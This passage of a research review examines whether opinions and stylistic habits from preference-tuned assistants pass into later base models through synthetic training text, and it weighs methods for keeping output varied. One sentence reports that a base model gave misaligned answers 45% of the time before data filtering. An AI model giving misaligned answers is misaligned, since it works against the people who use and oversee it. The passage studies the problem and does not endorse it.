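2. Have both copies, and the untuned base model, write documents from the same neutral prompts.
3. Add each set of documents to the same human corpus, in the same proportion, and pretrain a new base model on each mixture.
4. Before any post-training, sample many answers from each new model and compare their opinion distributions.

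Drift from recycling alone should affect all three new models similarly. If the two trained on tuned text moved in opposite directions, the tuning would be the likely cause. To also detect a loss of spread, the researchers would have to ask questions with more than two possible answers.

The effect could be small. Suppose the tuned models in the car example give their own side 98% of the time and write a tenth of the text on the subject. A new model that learned its corpus perfectly would then answer yes 59.3% of the time if the tuned models favored yes, and 49.7% if they favored no. About 420 answers from each new model would usually be enough to detect that difference, but random variation between training runs could also produce a gap, so each mixture would need several runs.

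A difference of this size would show that tuned opinions reach later base models in diluted form. If the researchers repeated the cycle with the same preferences and the second pair of base models differed more than the first, the inherited opinions would be compounding.

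## Are newer base models already narrower before post-training?

Recent base models still write varied text in most settings, and no one has shown that they are narrower than older ones. But some become as repetitive as assistants when a prompt looks like the start of an assistant's answer. They could have learned this repetitiveness from earlier assistants or from human clichés.

With existing models, researchers can check for inherited narrowing most directly by testing base models, because an assistant's own post-training would narrow it anyway.

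Human text in the training data should keep the average effect small, but the effect could be much larger when a prompt resembles a chat with an assistant. So a base model can seem varied on one prompt and narrow on another.

### Similar answers before preference tuning

Fortier and colleagues first measured when answers become alike during post-training. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* study, using two model families, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. The table shows the average embedding similarity between answers to the same request.

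| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

They concluded that answers already converge strongly after SFT. This fits Olmo 3 better than Tulu 3, because the Tulu models stayed near the typical similarity that Schaeffer's team found between answers expressing different ideas (0.70 to 0.72) until DPO. The difference between the families agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the training data affect the stage of post-training at which diversity falls.

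The later stages hardly changed which requests got the most repetitive answers. The rank correlation from one stage to the next was between 0.87 and 0.99.

Fortier's team left base models out of this comparison because base models need specially written prompts. The figures therefore can't show whether SFT created the similarity or brought out something the base models had already learned.

### Rivers and sandwiches

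To find out, the team fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instructions with answers, plus 30 metaphors. None of the 30 dealt with the five test topics or used the images the model was likely to choose for them. When the team asked for 100 metaphors on each topic, the model still had clear favorites, such as a river for time. It had probably learned them in pretraining.

In separate runs, the team added one more metaphor per topic, using either the model's favorite image or a food, such as a sandwich for time. The table shows how often the model used its favorite image when the team fine-tuned all its weights.

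| Topic and favorite image | No added metaphor | Favorite added | Food added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

In four of the five topics, adding one example multiplied the favorite's odds by between 2.6 and 6.8. The model never used the added food images. Both results are consistent with an added example multiplying the existing odds, because odds near zero stay near zero even when multiplied by seven.

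With the food examples, the favorite's share also fell in every topic, and by more than half for nostalgia. The paper doesn't discuss this. An unusual example may make a model less repetitive even if the model doesn't copy it, though only repeated training runs could rule out chance.

Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. Their model learned to compare time to a sandwich when the SFT data contained five to seven copies of an example making that comparison, which is less than 1% of the small dataset. Real post-training data can be more repetitive than that, as with Olmo 3's stories about Elias and lighthouses, so an assistant may learn a favorite that its base model didn't have.

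### Base models that start like assistants

The team also tested three base models without any fine-tuning. A plain prompt introduced a metaphor about a topic in a sentence the model had to finish. A second prompt put three well-known metaphors before the unfinished sentence. A third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt.

The metaphors were fairly varied with the plain prompt, and the images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. With the assistant's opening, each model used one image for time much more often than any other, and showed a weaker version of this pattern on most other topics.

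| Base model | Time | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

A prompt can have this effect without mentioning an assistant. When the prompt contained three other common metaphors, 82% of the metaphors about time used a river and 17% used a thief. When it contained three less conventional ones, 27% used a river, 2% used a thief, and the rest used 26 different images. The model seems to continue in the style of the prompt, and a cheerful offer of help may suggest that a conventional answer will follow.

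A base model can do this without having lost any variety. Suppose a fifth of the metaphors for time in a corpus appear in lists of familiar sayings. In those lists, 80% of the metaphors use a river, compared with 5% elsewhere. Overall, 20% use a river. A model that learned this corpus perfectly would still use a river 80% of the time when a prompt looked like such a list.

### Did pretraining or earlier assistants cause it?

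Fortier and colleagues suggest that convergence may arise from the way language models learn. If so, it would appear even in a model trained on a corpus with no text written by AI assistants.

Two older base models wrote less varied text than their training data contained. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave base models the first three to five tokens of passages from their own training data. They compared the next few tokens each model wrote with those in the original passages, using a version of the Vendi score that discounts variety due to the different openings. For Pythia, the effective number of continuations fell from 263 in the training data to 242 in the model's output, even with unmodified sampling. For GPT-Neo, it fell from 260 to 239. Both models were trained on a corpus from 2020, so ChatGPT's text can't explain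 the loss.

The loss is only about 8%, though, and concerns a few tokens at a time, so it is much milder than using a river in 87% of metaphors. The pretraining objective doesn't reward narrowness either, since a model with the lowest possible prediction error would be exactly as varied as its corpus. Any general narrowing must come from imperfect learning, while narrowing on particular prompts can also come from the corpus.

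The other reading is that recent base models have partly inherited their convergence. All three models that Fortier's team prompted were trained after assistants' text had begun to spread. Even the oldest, Llama 3.1, has a data cutoff of 2023, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Olmo 3's developers also added instructions with answers during midtraining. On this reading, the phrase "Sure! Happy to help." leads the model to imitate text that assistants wrote, including its narrow range.

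Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other two models, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more instruction-like text in pretraining. Base models with later training data also link assistants' styles to their names more strongly, according to *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, the LessWrong experiment on borrowed names.

The base models' use of the thief metaphor is evidence against a simple version of this reading. Recent assistants mostly compare time to a river, as do all six sample answers that Fortier's team prints from Olmo 3's post-trained versions. If the base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 had learned their metaphor from earlier assistants' text, they should have favored the river too. The old human saying "Time is a thief" seems a likelier source. But one topic isn't enough to settle this, and the models may have seen text from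 assistants that favored other metaphors.

Fortier's experiments can't distinguish between the two readings, because they include no base model from before ChatGPT and no direct analysis of the training corpora. A preliminary check showed only that an image's frequency in the corpus doesn't predict convergence by itself.

### Older base models as controls

A researcher could give the same prompts to a base model that is too old to have learned from ChatGPT. Pythia, GPT-Neo and Llama 1 would qualify. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that Llama 1's developers named its data sources and their proportions. OpenAI's davinci-002 is another candidate. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which scientists value because it contains no fallout.

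If an older model also converged on one image after "Sure! Happy to help.", convergence would not require training on assistants' text. If the older model did not converge, the result would be harder to interpret, because older models are often smaller and trained on less text, and might be worse at identifying what kind of answer a prompt calls for.

The prompt with three familiar metaphors would help here because it contains no sign of an assistant. If old and new models narrowed equally after that prompt, but only the new ones narrowed after the assistant's opening, inheritance would explain the pattern more easily than a general difference in ability would.

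According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English published before 1930, 260 billion tokens in total. Its developers avoided using modern AI models to convert scanned pages to text, because such models can insert present-day facts. If Talkie's base model favored rivers and thieves, human writing alone would be enough to cause that preference. But a different favorite would prove little, since clichés change over a century.

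An easier test would be to run the three prompts on Olmo 3's public intermediate versions from before and after midtraining. If the assistant's opening had a strong effect only after midtraining, the likely source would be data the developers added on purpose, not text from the web.

Milička's team compared the style of an old base model with that of a newer one. They had models continue the first 500 words of British texts from many genres, then scored the continuations on six dimensions, such as how narrative or how impersonal the writing was. Davinci-002 did very well, especially on a dimension where most other models failed. But the base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human texts overall. Its continuations differed from the human texts about as much as the second parts of those texts differed from the first.

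That result is evidence against a strong general drift towards an assistant-like style, at least up to Llama 3.1. It is weaker evidence about variety, because the team measured average shifts in style, and a model prompted with 500 words of human prose is less likely to sound like an assistant. The newer model's size may also have hidden a small inherited effect.

### Why the 2023 and 2025 comparison doesn't settle it

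*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* seems to provide evidence that newer models are narrower. It compares opening paragraphs that a 2023 group and a 2025 group of models wrote for *New York Times* stories, using a detailed computer grammar of English to count the constructions and types of word in each sentence. The 2025 group used a less varied mix of both, and its punctuation was much less varied too.

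However, the 2023 group consisted of base models, such as Llama 1 and Falcon, while the 2025 group consisted of instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. Post-training alone could therefore explain the difference.

The two groups also had different prompts. The older base models continued from a headline and the first three words of the article. The newer tuned models were told to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of two or three sentences. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 35 to 39% of the older models' output and 1 to 4% of the newer models', compared with about a third of the real journalists' writing. The instructions may have caused part of the difference between the models.

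The 2023 base models used a more varied mix of word types than the journalists did, so some narrowing would have brought them closer to human writing.

### How varied are current base models?

In direct comparisons, recent base models remain much more varied than the assistants built on them. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Each model wrote the next comment in 1,024 Reddit conversations, eight times per conversation. In every pair, the base model's comments were more varied in both wording and meaning.

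The team also compared model-written and human comments with MAUVE, a score that is 1 when two collections of text are indistinguishable and falls if a model leaves out things that people write or adds things that they don't. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and on two collections of chats with AI assistants, and the tuned models scored much lower.

A badly narrowed base model probably wouldn't score so well. But even in the chats with assistants, the models wrote the human user's next message, not the assistant's reply. If inherited habits appear mainly when a base model writes as an assistant, this test would miss them.

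*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a test closer to an assistant's work, with 200 questions about common misconceptions and ten answers to each. The base version of Qwen3 14B gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers per question, and the tuned version gave 3.6. All ten answers counted as the same for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one. But the test grouped answers by shared word pairs, so two answers that made the same point in different words could count as distinct.

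Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows how much post-training narrowed it, but not whether the base model was already narrower than earlier ones. A base model could have lost a tenth of its range through its training data and still be far more varied than the assistant made from it. To measure that loss, researchers need to compare base models with each other.

Wu and Farnia's results allow a rough comparison of this kind, because they also tested OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3 with a more recent corpus than Pythia's. On very short continuations, OLMo fell about 12% short of its training data, compared with 8% for the two older models. On continuations of 16 to 64 tokens, its shortfall was about the same as theirs or smaller. The results therefore show no consistent sign that the newer model matched its corpus less closely. They can't show whether the corpus itself had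 narrowed, because Wu and Farnia measured each model against its own training data.

### What the next post-training does with an inherited habit

A difference between base models that is hard to notice can become obvious to users after post-training. Suppose post-training multiplies an option's odds by 16. If the base model uses the option 0.1% of the time, the assistant uses it 1.6% of the time. If inheritance has raised the base model's rate to 1%, the assistant's rate is 14%.

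In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of strengthening in models they had pretrained from scratch. Their training data combined mathematical text with three large collections of solved problems. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions in the first collection as computer code, Mixtral wrote those in the second as code in a different format, and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct wrote those in the third in ordinary language. The researchers could therefore tell which collection a new model was imitating.

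After pretraining on all three collections, a model with 150 million parameters used all three formats. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, rewarding each correct answer. Within one pass through the problems, the model was writing almost entirely in GPT-3.5's format. Its typical accuracy rose, but the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct had fallen slightly by the end of training.

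The format that was most common at first didn't always become dominant. In one run, 62% of a model's answers were initially in Mixtral's format and 28% in GPT-3.5's, but GPT-3.5's became dominant. When the researchers doubled the amount of Mixtral's text in pretraining, the initial shares were similar, but Mixtral's format became dominant, even though it had been less accurate at first. Models with a billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language instead.

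Under the RLHF formula, with a reward only for correctness, each format's final share should be proportional to its initial share times its accuracy. Both code formats would then have stayed in use, rather than one taking over so completely. The training process itself seems to have concentrated the output further. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some answers in another format, with little loss of accuracy.

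These experiments cover two steps of the loop. Models picked up habits from post-trained models' text during pretraining, and reinforcement learning then strengthened one of those habits. The conditions favored inheritance because the researchers deliberately put millions of model-written solutions into the corpus, some of them several times. The habits were answer formats, which are easier to recognize than a narrow range of ideas, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correctness rather than what people like.

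The takeovers also make it harder to infer inheritance from a finished assistant, because post-training can turn a base model's second most common choice into the most common one, as it seems to have done with Olmo 3's thief and river.

### A decisive experiment

To settle the question, researchers would have to control each base model's training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with text about AI and found that changing the pretraining data can change a base model's behavior before any post-training. On one set of questions, a base model trained on unfiltered data gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with filtered data and 4% with filtered data plus extra alignment material.

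An experiment on narrowing could use the same approach and extend the test proposed earlier for opinions:

1. Collect human text from before ChatGPT, pretrain a base model on it, and post-train a copy.
2. Have both versions write documents from the same prompts, with unmodified sampling.
3. Build corpora of equal size in which 0%, 1%, 10% or 50% of the text comes from one of the two versions and the rest is human.
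4. Pretrain new base models on these corpora with the same architecture and settings, several times for each corpus.
5. Measure their diversity with plain prompts, lists of examples and assistant-style openings.
6. Post-train all of them in the same way and measure again.
7. Repeat for several generations, with each line of models writing the synthetic text for its own next corpus.

The text from the untuned version is the key control because it separates any narrowing that post-training adds from the ordinary losses caused by recycling model output. The second measurement would show whether identical post-training erases or enlarges that difference.

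The researchers should apply any quality filter before they mix the texts. If applied afterward, a filter that favored assistant-like prose would raise the synthetic share in some corpora but not others. They could study the filter's effect in a separate run.

Suppose that people compare time to a river in 20% of their metaphors for time, and that post-training multiplies the odds of this comparison by 16. The table shows the toy model's estimate of how often the new base models would make it if they learned their corpora perfectly.

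| Synthetic share | Untuned text | Tuned text, first new generation | Tuned text, second new generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 26.0% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 57% |

At a synthetic share of 10%, about 800 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect the first rise, from 20% to 26%. Detecting the further rise to 26.5% would take more than 100,000 answers from each, and random differences between training runs could easily hide it. A test of whether narrowing compounds would therefore need a high synthetic share or rare phrases with a very large boost, where growth should be easier to see.

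If post-training resets models to a fixed behavior instead of multiplying their odds, the second new generation at a 50% share would stay at 50%. The researchers could then distinguish inheritance that compounds from inheritance that does not.

Small models would make the experiment affordable, but Zhao and colleagues found that models of different sizes ended up using different formats after the same pretraining. Researchers would need to test at least two sizes, and even then the results might not hold for the largest commercial models.

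## What would weaken the inheritance?

Developers could weaken the inheritance by lowering the boost g or the synthetic share α. Gentler preference tuning and prompts that ask for several different answers lower the boost. Removing machine-written text from a corpus lowers the synthetic share.

A rare phrase spreads only if αg is above 1, so halving α is as effective at stopping it as halving g. For common options, the two changes have different effects. Suppose people use an option half the time, post-training multiplies its odds by four, and models write half of every corpus. The table shows how often later models in the toy model use the option in the long run.

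| Change | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| Boost halved to 2 | 64% | 78% |
| Synthetic share halved to 25% | 59% | 85% |

A smaller boost makes more difference to the assistant's users, and a smaller synthetic share makes more difference to the next base model.

### Post-training for a wider range of answers

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which has separate settings for closeness to the reference model and variety of answers, instead of controlling both with β. The method relies on the fact that a KL divergence is a difference between two terms. The first is the cross-entropy, H(π, π₀) = −Σ π(y) log π₀(y), which is high when the tuned model writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. The second is the tuned model's own entropy, H(π). Soft Preference Learning weights them separately and maximizes

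Σ π(y) r(y) + λ H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

If λ equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. Otherwise, the odds between two answers after tuning are

π₁(y)/π₁(y′) = ( π₀(y)/π₀(y′) )^(β/λ) × ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/λ)

In the earlier example, two answers are equally common and raters prefer one of them 60 to 40. With β at 0.1, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the favorite's boost from about 58 to 7.6 and its share from 98.3% to 88%. With λ at 1, its share is 60%, which matches the raters' preference.

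A larger λ also shrinks the differences in likelihood that come from the reference model. At λ = 0.2, if raters like two answers equally and the reference model gives one a hundredth as often as the other, that answer ends up a tenth as likely as the other. This makes a rarely used metaphor more likely, but it does the same for a clumsy sentence unless the reward model scores it low.

The effect of Soft Preference Learning is like raising the temperature of whole answers while keeping their ranking the same as under DPO. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, and a single bad token can ruin an answer. Slocum's team compared the two approaches on a Mistral model, pairing each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine pairings,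 and it beat every sampling method they tried in six.

On hard grade-school math problems with 128 attempts per problem, the method beat standard DPO by 10%. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where a model gains little from trying something unusual. Quality also dropped at high values of λ, so the best results came from settings that fell well short of matching the raters' proportions.

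Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO formula but change the pairs of answers it learns from:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A threshold defines good and poor answers. At 30%, the good ones score in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and the poor ones in the bottom 30%.
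3. The rarest good answer becomes the preferred one, and the most common poor answer becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the model on this pair.

The new method favors rare answers in training, so it can push the boost of a common favorite below 1. When asked 10,000 times for a random person's first name, birthplace and job, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. On average, 24% of the names, cities and jobs in its valid answers were distinct. When the model trained on its own fresh answers, ordinary DPO reduced that share to 9% and the new method raised it to 54%.

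For stories, the team trained models to suggest five keywords for a title, then had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each set. The table shows the number of different words in the 16 stories for each title, and the average score a reward model gave those stories.

| Source of the keywords | Different words | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
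| New method, threshold 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| New method, threshold 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| New method, threshold 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

Quality falls slightly at a threshold of 30%. But since the tuned models supplied only the keywords, the test doesn't show that they would write varied prose themselves. Neither experiment covered opinions.

Better reward models might help too. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models agreed less with the average human rating when raters found the answers about equally good or disagreed with each other. If a reward model scores equally good answers differently, tuning will favor one of them for no good reason. Part of the weaker agreement is statistical, though, because any correlation tends to fall when the items compared are nearly equal. And a reward model that gave equally good answers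 equal scores would still pass on a taste that most raters share.

Supervised fine-tuning can also restore variety if the examples are varied enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety with the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. If the public splits 55 to 45 on banning cars from city centers, two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Two answers from an assistant that says yes 98% of the time match with probability 0.96, which is 1.9 times as high.

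The researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers from three large surveys. They compared each model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers match, with that of the respondents. Before training, the typical ratio of the model's probability to the respondents' was between 1.6 and 2.9 in three of the models. After enough training, it was close to 1 in all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1.

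They also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model. A model that has learned its target well must therefore be about as varied as the target. But a model can be as varied as its target and still favor different answers. If the target said yes 55% of the time and no 45%, a model that did the reverse would still have a ratio of exactly 1.

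In the loop, this kind of training moves g towards 1 on the subjects it covers. It needs human answers to many questions, and later preference tuning could narrow the model again.

### Asking for several answers

Users can get more variety from an assistant without retraining it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but will give something like the range it learned in pretraining if asked for a distribution.

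*Verbalized Sampling* tested commercial and open models, with 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The table shows an average diversity score based on embeddings, with a maximum of 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain from verbalized sampling comes from asking for five answers, and asking for probabilities adds less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no benefit from the probabilities in its tests. When GPT-4o gave 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request for all possible answers scored 92.8% on coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

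The basic method also lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Versions that had the model reason first or that spread the request over several turns mostly avoided this loss. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones.

Asking a model for several different answers and choosing among them could weaken the inheritance. Suppose an assistant compares time to a river in 80% of its metaphors, but bloggers ask it for five different metaphors and get one river among them. If they are 1.5 times as likely to pick the river as any one alternative, they publish it 1.5/5.5, or 27%, of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. But if every blogger received the same five metaphors, five clichés would spread instead of one.

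Few people are likely to write such prompts for everyday requests, so the method may have more effect when developers generate training data. Zhang's team had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition math problems and another model solve them, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the results. Qwen's accuracy on three math tests was 27.2% before fine-tuning. It fell to 26.1% when the problems were requested one at a time, but rose to 30.5% when they were requested in lists of five and to 32.7% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. These gains give developers a practical reason to ask for variety, whether or not it reduces narrowing in later models.

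*PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, is a training method meant to make variety available on demand. In math and coding, it kept answers varied during reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary SFT had led to a collapse in variety. But like verbalized sampling, it changes published text only if users ask for variety.

Changing the default sampling settings is easier, but it helps less. Jiang's team tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less likely than the most likely one. The share of cases with a similarity above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%. They concluded that developers should also protect diversity in training, because sampling methods leave users to deal with the problem.

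### Do several assistants write more varied text than one?

A developer could fine-tune a model on text from several assistants, so that no single assistant determines its style. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) started with about 15,000 instructions that people had answered. The researchers generated new answers with either one Llama model or four models from different families, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on each set and on the human answers.

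Researchers measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's habits by calculating their perplexity under that model, where a higher value means less predictable text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average perplexity was 1.26 after training on one small model's answers, 1.38 after training on four small models' answers and 2.68 after training on human answers. Using four source models instead of one therefore closed about 8% of the perplexity gap between training on one model's answers and training on human answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model with mid-sized source models, it closed about 9%.

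Models trained on mixed answers also predicted human text better than those trained on answers from a single source. But the single source was always a Llama model, so part of the benefit may come from using other companies' models rather than from mixing. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is an indirect measure of variety. The human answers were also only about a third as long as the models' answers, which could make the human answers harder to predict.

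Mixing answers from different assistants can't help much where those answers are already similar. Jiang's team found that answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Answers that address the same request with different ideas would probably score near the lower figure, but the upper one suggests real overlap. The team also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average, though all 50 could have come from one model if each model had its own distinctive answers.

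Mixing assistants won't remove a preference they all share, such as the one for the river. It should work better for habits that differ between companies, such as favorite character names, because averaging across assistants greatly reduces the boost to a name that only one of them favors.

### Removing machine-written text

Drayson and colleagues tested whether a detector can prevent losses when nobody knows which texts a model wrote. They trained a small classifier on human text and the output of 27 language models, then used it to score every text in a mixed pool. They drew the next training set from the pool at random, giving more weight to texts the classifier rated more likely to be human. The set was 1.5 times as large as the pool, and no text could appear more than ten times.

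They tested resampling from generation 0 to generation 9 with GPT-2 and SmolLM2, fine-tuning each new model on the resampled Wikipedia text, and trained other models on the whole pool for comparison. When SmolLM2 wrote at a temperature of 0.9 and half the pool was human text, resampling left the last model's diversity score 11% higher and its perplexity on real text 1.5% lower. When only a third was human, diversity was 20% higher and perplexity 3.1% lower, but a score for overall resemblance to human text fell by 10% and 13%, respectively, in the two cases.

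With equal amounts of human and machine text, training on the resampled data produced better results than training on the human text alone. Drayson's team took this as evidence that some synthetic text is useful if a developer selects it well. But the resampled sets contained three times as many examples as the human text, counting repeats, so longer training may explain part of the advantage.

The results cover small models, fine-tuning and text without preference tuning. The detector's accuracy fell from 95% on the kinds of text it had trained on to 86% on new subjects and GPT-4's writing.

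Filtering training data with even an imperfect detector can considerably lower α, the synthetic share. If the detector catches 73% of machine text and wrongly removes 1% of human text, as Open Pangram roughly does in English, a synthetic share of 10% falls to about 3%. A phrase would then need to be boosted by a factor of about 34 to spread, instead of 10. But He and Govindan's detector missed every test site written by some of the newest models, so a developer using it would remove mainly older models' text. A detector that misclassifies formal human prose as machine text would also remove some of the variety it was meant to protect.

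Filtering training data with an AI-text detector may also reduce how much later models pick up stock phrases, because text that gets past the detector probably has fewer obvious stylistic habits. It may do little about the narrowing of opinions, because a one-sided essay in unusual prose can pass as human writing.

Developers don't need a detector to filter synthetic text out of pages archived before ChatGPT's release, and reusing these pages for every generation of models keeps human phrasing and disagreement in the training data. But old pages can't supply new slang, recent events or changes in public opinion. Text about a 2026 event was written after ChatGPT's release, so the synthetic share may be highest on the subjects that old pages can't cover.

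A developer who removed all model-written text would probably need much more web data or have to accept a weaker model. Niklaus's team got its best benchmark scores when 60 to 80% of the training data was synthetic. Developers can more easily remove model-written web pages, which nobody designed for training, and keep the synthetic text they control.

### Making synthetic text more varied

If a developer wants to keep α high, the remaining option is to lower g. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence tried to do this at scale. The team pretrained four of its six open models on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. If the synthetic text covered all subjects evenly, a boost of only about 2.2 would be enough for a rare phrase to spread.

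The team found that a model asked repeatedly for programming problems tends to write similar ones, so they built each prompt from one of 1,304 programming concepts, a random piece of real code and a set of "diversity knobs", such as the difficulty, the field of application and how vaguely to state the task. The concepts and knobs alone allowed about 66 billion combinations. Even among tasks that shared a concept, only 1% of five-token sequences overlapped on average.

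For essays, plans and other prose, the team started with about six million questions and retrieved eight documents for each from an index of nearly a billion. A model then used those documents to write a specified kind of text, such as a legal memo or a lesson plan. This produced 3.2 trillion tokens.

The team measured repetition with a compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more because it replaces each repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier copy. Reasoning documents generated by the final method compressed only slightly more than natural web text and code, even when the team compressed many documents together. Documents from an earlier version of the method, which used neither retrieval nor knobs, were more repetitive.

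Compression takes little enough compute to use on very large datasets, but like deduplication it mainly detects repeated wording, not repeated ideas. The team treats it as a complement to checks of meaning and quality. A single model, GPT-OSS-120B, also wrote most of the prose, so the same opinions could recur across many genres.

The team also read samples of the data, found that 73% of the programming tasks ended with "Good luck!", and deleted the phrase. The boost for that habit fell to practically zero. But developers can delete only the habits they notice, and a recurring plot or a cautious tone is harder to remove than two words at the end of a document.

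Selecting web pages can also narrow a corpus. K2-Horizon's developers scored each page with three quality classifiers and used the highest score, so a page needed to score well on only one. This should preserve more kinds of writing than a single classifier would, unless all three give higher scores to assistant-like prose.

### When developers want inheritance

Developers often use synthetic text to pass traits from one model to another. K2-Horizon's developers note that web pages rarely show a writer explaining an idea to a beginner, planning within a budget or weighing alternatives step by step, so they had models write such texts to teach base models these behaviors before post-training. The extra alignment material in *Alignment Pretraining* served a similar purpose. A filter that removed every trace of earlier assistants would also remove these benefits.

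Synthetic text can also widen a corpus. If people seldom write out their reasoning, a million varied worked solutions add material that is scarce in human text. The K2-Horizon team hypothesizes that a base model with this broader range will gain more from post-training.

Some of the variety that post-training removes is only error. Karouzos and colleagues found that this was true of most of the variety lost on one set of coding problems. Slocum's results on easy math problems support this, since the narrower model did better on them.

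K2-Horizon's developers kept most synthetic solutions without checking the answers, because a solution that ends in a wrong number can still contain thousands of tokens of sound reasoning. Strict checking would have discarded this reasoning and made the data less diverse. They removed only faults that spoil much of a document, such as endless loops. This is reasonable for pretraining, where a model learns from every token, but a user who sees only the final answer would judge the same text differently.

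Developers also don't need to keep increasing the synthetic share to benefit capable models. The K2-Horizon team trained small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict larger models' scores. The mixture that worked best at 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion, because math and assistant-style data help small models quickly but then stop helping, while web text keeps helping. The predicted difference was only about two points, but it gives developers of large models a reason to keep plenty of web text.

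### Which variety is worth keeping?

For arithmetic, a developer can keep different methods and discard wrong results. For metaphors, almost any range of images is better than a river every time, and the developer doesn't need to match how often people use each one. For opinions, how often each one appears does matter, and no formula can supply the right proportions.

Soft Preference Learning with λ = 1 nearly reproduces the proportions of the raters' preferences, which is fair only if the raters represent the people the model serves. Fine-tuning on surveys replaces the raters with survey respondents, but the developer still has to choose a country, a year and a set of questions. Diverse Preference Optimization needs a measure of rarity, and a measure based on single words would reward a response for using new names even if its views were common.

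Proportional answers would also be harmful on some subjects. If 30% of the public believes a medical myth, an assistant shouldn't state it as fact in 30% of its answers. It could instead tell everyone that many people believe the myth and explain why it is wrong. On whether to ban cars from city centers, an assistant could preserve the minority's view by presenting both sides in every answer, rather than taking different sides in different conversations. If people published these answers, both views would reach the next corpus, even though the answers looked much the same. A low diversity score can therefore miss a wide range of views within each text.

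Users and online communities have some influence because they choose what to publish, and disagreement between communities can preserve several favored answers. But developers have much more influence, usually without consulting anyone, when they set the KL penalty (β), hire raters, choose teacher models and filter the corpus. Outsiders could judge those decisions better if developers published how a base model and the assistant trained from it each answer the same contested questions, along with the survey or other standard they were trying to match.
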